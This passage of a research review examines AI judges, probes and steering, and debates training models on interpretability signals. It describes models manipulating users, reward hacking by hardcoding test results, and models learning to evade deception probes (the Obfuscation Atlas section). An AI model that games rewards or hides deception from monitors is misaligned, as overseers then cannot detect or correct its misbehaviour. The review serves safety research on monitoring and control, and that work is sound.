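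The conference abstract of *Breaking the Mirror* describes this instability as a key limitation. The researchers suggest that legitimate and illegitimate self-preference may lie along different directions, or that the activations don't encode them linearly. The difference-of-averages vectors may simply push the judge towards choosing the other model, since they reverse nearly all of Llama's votes for itself, deserved or not, and leave most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. The researchers also suspect that position bias affected these vectors, although they had discarded pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the answers.

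They also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference. It reversed none of the biased verdicts but supposedly all of the legitimate ones. That would be a strange effect for a warning, so the second figure may be the share of legitimate verdicts that stayed the same.

The labels are another reason to doubt the 97%. When people checked the majority votes, they agreed with 85% of those in the legitimate group and 91% in the group favouring GPT-3.5, but only 44% in the supposedly biased group. In that last group, people therefore agreed with Llama's original choice slightly more often than with the "correction", so reversing nearly all of those verdicts would have made the judge agree with people slightly less often.

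### Steering the model under assessment

Steering can also help a judge without changing the judge's own activations. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steered the model that wrote the answer to produce a more honest alternative. The judge then saw both answers side by side, and the evaluator used only the original's score.

Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, wrote the answers. The researchers gave it ordinary questions, with and without an instruction to manipulate the user, for example by implying expertise it lacked or by promoting the use of AI. They validated the data with human annotators and another judge, and kept nine of the thirteen kinds of manipulation. They then used a single example to optimise a vector at layer 10 that made the honest answer more likely even when the prompt asked for manipulation.

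AUROC measured how well the judge's manipulation scores separated the two groups of answers. Averaged over the nine kinds, it rose from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 with the steered alternative, and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The next table pools all the answers instead of averaging over kinds, and adds a smaller judge and a second task, detecting flattery in feedback on poems.

| Judge and task | Original answer alone | With steered alternative |
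|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1, flattery | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, flattery | 0.709 | 0.848 |

The alternative helped when the judge had room to improve and could use the comparison. GPT-4.1 already detected most of the flattery, which was fairly obvious, and the extra text made it less accurate. On manipulation, the weaker judge did worse mainly on pairs it had ranked correctly without the alternative.

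GPT-4.1's gains on manipulation came mostly from the 65 of 360 pairs that it had misranked when it saw each answer alone. On those pairs, the AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.815. Part of that rise is regression to the mean, since pairs chosen because the judge got them wrong tend to look better on any second measurement. The increase over all 360 pairs isn't inflated by this effect.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering doesn't need to be as reliable here as in a deployed model, because nobody uses the steered text as an answer and a failed attempt leaves the original assessment intact. However, a poor alternative can mislead the judge. In their comparison, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.778 when the alternative was a second random answer from the model. A prompt asking the model to be objective and honest achieved nearly half of steering's gain, with an AUROC of 0.876.

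The vector may encode a style, such as hedging and disclaimers, as well as honesty. Steered answers more often mentioned that an AI had written them. The manipulation came from explicit instructions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that manipulates users without being asked.

### Steering compared with reading

| | Reading with a probe | Steering the judge | Steering the assessed model |
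|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Judge's saved activations | Judge's activations while it runs | Assessed model's activations while it runs; the judge can be closed |
| **Data** | Human labels for the comparisons | Matched pairs or examples of biased verdicts, plus labels to check accuracy | At least one example of an honest answer, plus labelled answers to check detection |
| **What changes** | Nothing in the judge; the evaluator gets a second judgment | The judge's verdict | The text that the judge sees |
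| **Main risk** | The probe detects something other than quality | The edit spoils correct verdicts | A poor alternative misleads the judge |

Steering has an advantage over probes when human labels are scarce, because its matched pairs can be made automatically with edits such as adding a note about reviewers. But there is stronger evidence that probes improve judgments. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes agreed with people more often than the verdicts did on several benchmarks. Removing the length direction from the judges did not improve agreement with people.

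The harm from a bad probe is also easier to limit than the harm from bad steering, because the evaluator still has the judge's original verdict and can compare it with the probe's output. This is the case when bias directions are used only to predict which scores an edit will lower. A steered judge outputs only the altered verdict, so the evaluator must run the judge again without steering to detect the damage.

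Steering also creates a security risk. Mukherjee and Sitaram warn that someone could reverse the sign of a bias direction and strengthen the bias instead. A person with access to the running judge could make it favour long answers, or answers in a certain position, without changing the prompt.

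## Training on probe scores

A probe's scores can also help train a new model, in place of a judge's verdicts. Training strains the probe more than evaluation does, because it favours high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because the probe is wrong about them. The strain depends on how often training returns to the probe:

- In labelling, the probe marks the better answer in each pair of a fixed collection, and a model trains on those labels. The probe's mistakes enter the data, but nothing searches for more of them.
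- In selection, a model writes many answers to one question and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. Answers that the probe overrates are more likely to get through than answers it underrates.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives the probe's scores as rewards, changes and writes again, often for hundreds of rounds. If some kind of mistake raises the reward, the model learns to write more answers that cause it.

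When a probe reads a frozen judge, training can change only the text the judge receives. When the probe reads the model being trained, training also changes the activations that a given text produces, so the probe can stop working even on text it used to score correctly.

### Labelling a training set

Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs of answers in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and people. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a small model on each set of labels. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels.

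| Pairs and judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2-9B | 1.5 billion | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 billion | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

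In the first row, probe labels close about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. The judge's verdicts were right on only 53% of the LLMBar pairs, and the smaller model trained on those verdicts did slightly worse than guessing. The LLMBar test set has 80 pairs, so the smaller model's 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.35 to 0.57 with verdict labels and 0.70 to 0.88 with probe labels. For the larger model, the two intervals overlap.

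A preference for shorter answers could explain the whole LLMBar result. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799 on this benchmark, which would be about 64 of 80 pairs. The smaller model got 63 right after training on probe labels and 66 after training on human ones, so in either case it could have learned little more than that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't report a training run on length-balanced pairs. A run with labels from the shorter-answer rule would also have helped show how much the probe added.

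Length could account for the RewardBench 2 results too. The benchmark's surface-confound score of 0.96 is the highest of the eight, although Mukherjee and Sitaram describe it as less confounded. The models trained on human labels scored 0.960 to 0.963, the same as a classifier that uses only length. Probe labels improved on verdict labels by 0.011 to 0.026, but the gain was zero when the researchers repeated the run in the last row.

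The gains on RewardBench 2 are small because training on verdict labels already worked well there, even though the average judge's order-averaged verdict is right only 68% of the time. If the two judges were typical, the trained models were far more accurate than their labels. This can happen when the labelling mistakes follow no consistent pattern, because training averages over them. On LLMBar, the mistakes mostly favour the longer answer, so the model learns to prefer longer answers.

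The effect of training set size fits this explanation. For the 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, the advantage of probe labels was 0.029 with 256 or 512 pairs and 0.011 with all 1,387. Extra pairs make up for scattered mistakes in the verdicts, so better labels matter most when there are few pairs.

All these figures measure how well a trained model ranks existing answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not test whether people prefer the answers the model writes.

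### Picking the best of many answers

We can estimate the downside of selection with a short calculation. Let an answer's score be S = Q + E, where Q is its real quality and E is an error unrelated to quality. Suppose both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A model writes 16 answers, and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score.

- The highest of 16 random draws from such a curve averages 1.77. With a perfect score, the expected quality of the chosen answer would therefore be 1.77.
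- The variances add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
- Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25.

Compared with a perfect score, the imperfect score lowers the chosen answer's expected quality by 0.52 points, and it makes the answer look twice as good as it is. In general, expected quality equals the expected quality with a perfect score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 here. Selection therefore still improves quality, and it improves it more when there are more candidates. With 256 answers, expected quality rises to about 2.0, compared with 2.8 for a perfect score.

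Rare, large errors can reverse that last result. Suppose the probe also overrates 1% of answers by ten points, whatever their quality. A set of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one of these, and a set of 256 has a 92% chance. The expected quality of the chosen answer falls from about 1.1 with 16 answers to about 0.6 with 256.

Errors that favour bad answers are even worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.22 points worse than one chosen at random. A judge that favours long answers could make errors like this on questions where longer answers are usually worse.

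Reinforcement learning adds a further problem when the error depends on something the model can change. Purely random errors don't build up over many rounds, because the model can't learn to produce them. But if the error depends on length, for example, the model can learn to write longer answers. Suppose the score is quality plus x, where x is an answer's excess length. Suppose also that training can raise quality by at most one point, and that excess length lowers quality by 0.1x².

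| Excess length | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | −3.9 | 3.1 |

The score is highest at an excess length of 5, so training pushes answers toward that length, even though they are worse there than the untrained model's. The score would still rise steadily during training. Freezing the judge doesn't help, because length is a property of the text.

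### Probes as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model with rewards that came largely from probes. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims in long factual answers. The model was Gemma-3-12B, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question that calls for many specific facts.
2. One probe marks off each checkable claim, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.
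3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model sees the claim again in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply.
4. A reward probe estimates the chance that the reply dealt with the error. It reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes the reply. Corrections and retractions have separate reward probes.
5. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high rewards more likely.

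The frozen copy is in effect an AI judge, and the reward comes from probes that read its activations. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. Gemini checked about five million claims from the original model's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. When the original model tried to correct such claims, only 15% of its corrections worked. Retracting a claim is easier, and 69% of its retractions were correct.

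Getting the rewards from Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Computing the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that didn't come from the model making fewer mistakes in the first place. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims.
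- 35 points came from inserting the replies into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from replies that resolved the errors they addressed.

Without inserted replies, the trained model's reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction with the same monitoring and inserted replies. Much of the 58% therefore comes from the correction procedure, which works without reinforcement learning.

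The 58% also includes the effect of selection, since the system wrote 32 replies for each flagged claim and chose among them. In a separate test of selection alone, the untrained model wrote 256 replies per claim, and the researchers chose one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own stated scores from 1 to 10. The replies chosen by the probes dealt with the error nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by the stated scores. As in most tests of probes against verdicts, the comparison was uneven, because the probes had the benefit of Gemini's labels.

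Success kept rising up to 256 candidates. If the probes had heavily overrated a small share of bad replies, as in the calculation above, success should have levelled off or fallen. The selection method also limited the damage such replies could do. It took a majority vote on whether to maintain, retract or correct, then chose the highest-scoring reply that took the winning option.

### Safeguards in the hallucination experiment

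Prasad and colleagues did not rely on the frozen copy alone. Their reward included several other limits:

- The original model also judged each reply's text. An unreadable reply scored −0.2 and a vague one scored 0, whatever the probe's estimate.
- They kept probe scores between 0.10 and 0.95, so a reply gained nothing from an extreme score.
- Retractions could earn at most 0.65, and an adjustable penalty held them to about 40% of replies. Otherwise the model might have learned to retract everything, since retracting is easier than correcting.
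- A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour.
- The two probes that find and flag false claims were not part of the reward.

After 360 steps, the researchers looked for signs that the model had learned an easy way to score well, such as making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged. Results on ten standard benchmarks were also similar. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

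The weakest part of this evidence is that Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of false correction, the probes would learn to reward such corrections and the evaluation would count them as successes. The researchers audited samples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. They conclude that in this case the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, and acknowledge that further training might change that.

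### When the probe reads the model in training

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the model being trained. The model writes programs and earns rewards when they pass tests. It can cheat by writing the expected test results into the program instead of solving the problem. The cheating arose naturally in this environment, whereas earlier studies had directly rewarded harmful output. In some runs, a high score from a deception probe on the model's activations reduces the reward.

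Some models trained on probe scores stayed honest, but in others the activations changed so that the probe no longer responded to deceptive output. A model can also learn to get good probe scores without becoming honest.

The changes in activations appeared during reinforcement learning whether or not the probe's score affected the reward. An evaluator could therefore keep a probe out of training and still find afterwards that it no longer works. This failure comes from changes in the model itself, unlike the failures on new topics or prompt formats, so testing the probe on more varied text beforehand wouldn't reveal it.

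The penalty increased only the other kind of failure, where the model's behaviour adapts to the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* includes a theoretical argument that this is what policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, should produce. The gradient of the expected reward suggests why. Let θ be the model's parameters, π(y) the probability that it writes the output y, and R(y) the reward, which depends on θ when the probe reads the model's own activations. Then

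∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

The first term makes high-reward outputs more likely. The second improves the probe's score by changing the activations behind a given output, without changing the text. Policy-gradient methods use only the first term because they treat the reward as a fixed number. They don't directly train the activations to improve the score, although the activations can still shift as a side effect. Adding the probe's score to the training loss and differentiating through it restores the second term.

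The study also found that models remained honest when the penalty from the probe was large enough and training strongly limited how far the model could move from its starting point. So such probes can in principle be used as a training signal. A developer still has to find out how strong the penalty and the limit must be for a given task, and needs a reliable way to recognise an honest result.

In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes chose equally good replies whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, although the researchers checked this in only one run. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a probe unreliable. The two experiments differ in both task and training method, so we can't tell from them why the results differed.

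### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave the practice its nickname in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need tools that examine how the model reached those outputs in order to detect misbehaviour. Training on such a tool rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that the tool misses. Once the tool detects no problems, the developer can't tell which of the two the training produced.

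As a hypothetical example, suppose one training run in five produces a deceptive model, and a detector not used in training flags 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A model that passes has a 1.3% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose that training on the detector halves the number of deceptive models, but the detector then flags only 20% of those that remain and still flags 5% of honest ones. A model that passes now has an 8.6% chance of being deceptive. With these numbers, training on the detector lowers a passing model's chance of being deceptive only if the detector still catches at least 89% of deceptive models afterwards.

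Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends studying this kind of training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He does not know whether developers should use it on the most advanced models. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals may also make some goals easier to specify, for example by showing whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test.

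Nanda argues that training tends to find the easiest way to a higher reward. If defeating the probe is the only way to do well on a task, the probe has to be very robust. If good behaviour is also available and nearly as easy, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. In the hallucination result, correcting a false claim may meet that condition when the model already has the right fact. The condition is less likely to hold when cheating is much easier than solving the problem, as with a hard programming task.

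He also doubts that there is much to lose yet, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." He adds that if training breaks a linear probe, other tools may still work. Critics in the comments reply that developers would use a method that seemed to stop cheating without first checking whether it only hid the cheating. They think anyone who wants to train on internals should have to show that an independent detector still works.

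Nanda worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so than about training against a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one and find the information again. Repeated refitting trains away each new encoding in turn, which could eventually leave a model that no probe can read. One commenter objects that a refitted probe is no less likely to work than the original was. Nanda answers that the pressure accumulates, because each round pushes the model toward being unreadable by any probe.

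Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of this training for language models. He would still study systems in which the reward changes one part and the probe reads another, so that training can't directly distort what the probe reads. He compares this to human compassion, which responds to what a person believes about a friend's suffering but can't directly rewrite the belief. In a later note he adds that such a system could still arrive by chance at behaviour that avoids the probe, and would then learn to repeat it.

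A probe on a frozen judge has the separation that Byrnes describes, so the objection to training on internals is weaker. The judge's activations remain as readable as before, and an evaluator can fit a new probe to them at any time. The trained model may still learn to write text that the probe overrates, but that risk exists with any judge. A commenter on Nanda's post notes that a conventional reward model is much like a probe on the last layer, and developers have trained against such models for years.

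*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours being more open to training on such stand-ins for good behaviour, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has a commercial interest in this question because it wants to use interpretability to monitor and correct models during training. In response to these plans, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) asks whether the company is managing the risk that such training eventually degrades interpretability tools.

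Experiments so far don't settle whether to train on probe scores. *The Obfuscation Atlas* supports the critics by showing that penalising a probe's score can teach a model to evade the probe. But it also weakens the case for keeping probes out of training, because ordinary reinforcement learning can make probes less reliable even when their scores aren't used.

### A second probe kept out of training

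A developer who trains on a probe's scores can keep a second probe in reserve and compare the two probes' scores as training proceeds. If the first probe's scores rise and the reserve probe's don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the first probe's mistakes.

The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the reserve probe's errors are independent of the reward probe's. In the best-of-16 example, the chosen answer scores 2.50 on the reward probe and has a real quality of 1.25. If the reserve probe is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of r with the reward probe's, its expected score for that answer is 1.25 + 1.25r.

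| Correlation between errors | Reward probe's score | Reserve probe's score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Two probes that read the same layer and learned from the same labels will probably make similar mistakes, so the one held in reserve would miss most of the problem. A better reserve probe would read a different judge and learn from different raters' labels. It should also read a frozen model, because a probe on a model still in training can fail just because the model's activations drift.

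Developers also have to keep the reserve probe out of smaller decisions. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best reserve score is doing best-of-20 selection on that probe.

Signals can also leak into training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' written reasoning to the oversight signal in training. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer who wants to keep a probe out of training therefore needs to check the training code and logs regularly.

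### Fresh labels, limits on drift and stopping rules

The most direct check is to have people label the trained model's latest answers, since labels on older answers can't reveal a probe error that only the new ones trigger. The raters should compare new answers with the original model's without knowing which is which. Suppose the probe scores the new answer higher in 80% of 200 pairs, while people prefer it in 55%. The 95% interval for the human figure is about 48% to 62%. It includes 50%, so the labels don't show that the model has improved, but it is far enough below 80% to show that the probe greatly overstates any improvement.

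The usual limit on drift is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which makes it less likely to produce unusual text on which nobody has tested the probe. But it doesn't protect against the probe's mistakes on text close to what the reference model already writes, such as a preference for slightly longer answers.

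The choice of reference model matters as much as β. Prasad and colleagues used a β of 0.02 and replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty covered only drift since the last replacement. A developer worried about cumulative drift could keep the original model as the reference throughout, or at least keep measuring the distance from it.

Stopping rules work best if the developer sets them before training, when there is no rising score to argue with. Training might stop under any of these conditions:

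- The reward probe's average score has risen at two checks in a row, but the reserve probe's has not.
- Raters prefer the new answers less often than they did at the previous check, by more than chance would explain.
- Answer length, or another surface feature, has moved outside a range fixed in advance.
- The KL divergence from the original model has passed a set limit.

In the hallucination experiment, most of the improvement came by step 300 of 360. Once progress slows like this, further training helps less but still risks making the probe less reliable. After stopping, the developer should return to the last version that passed every check and test it on human labels that weren't used to decide when to stop.
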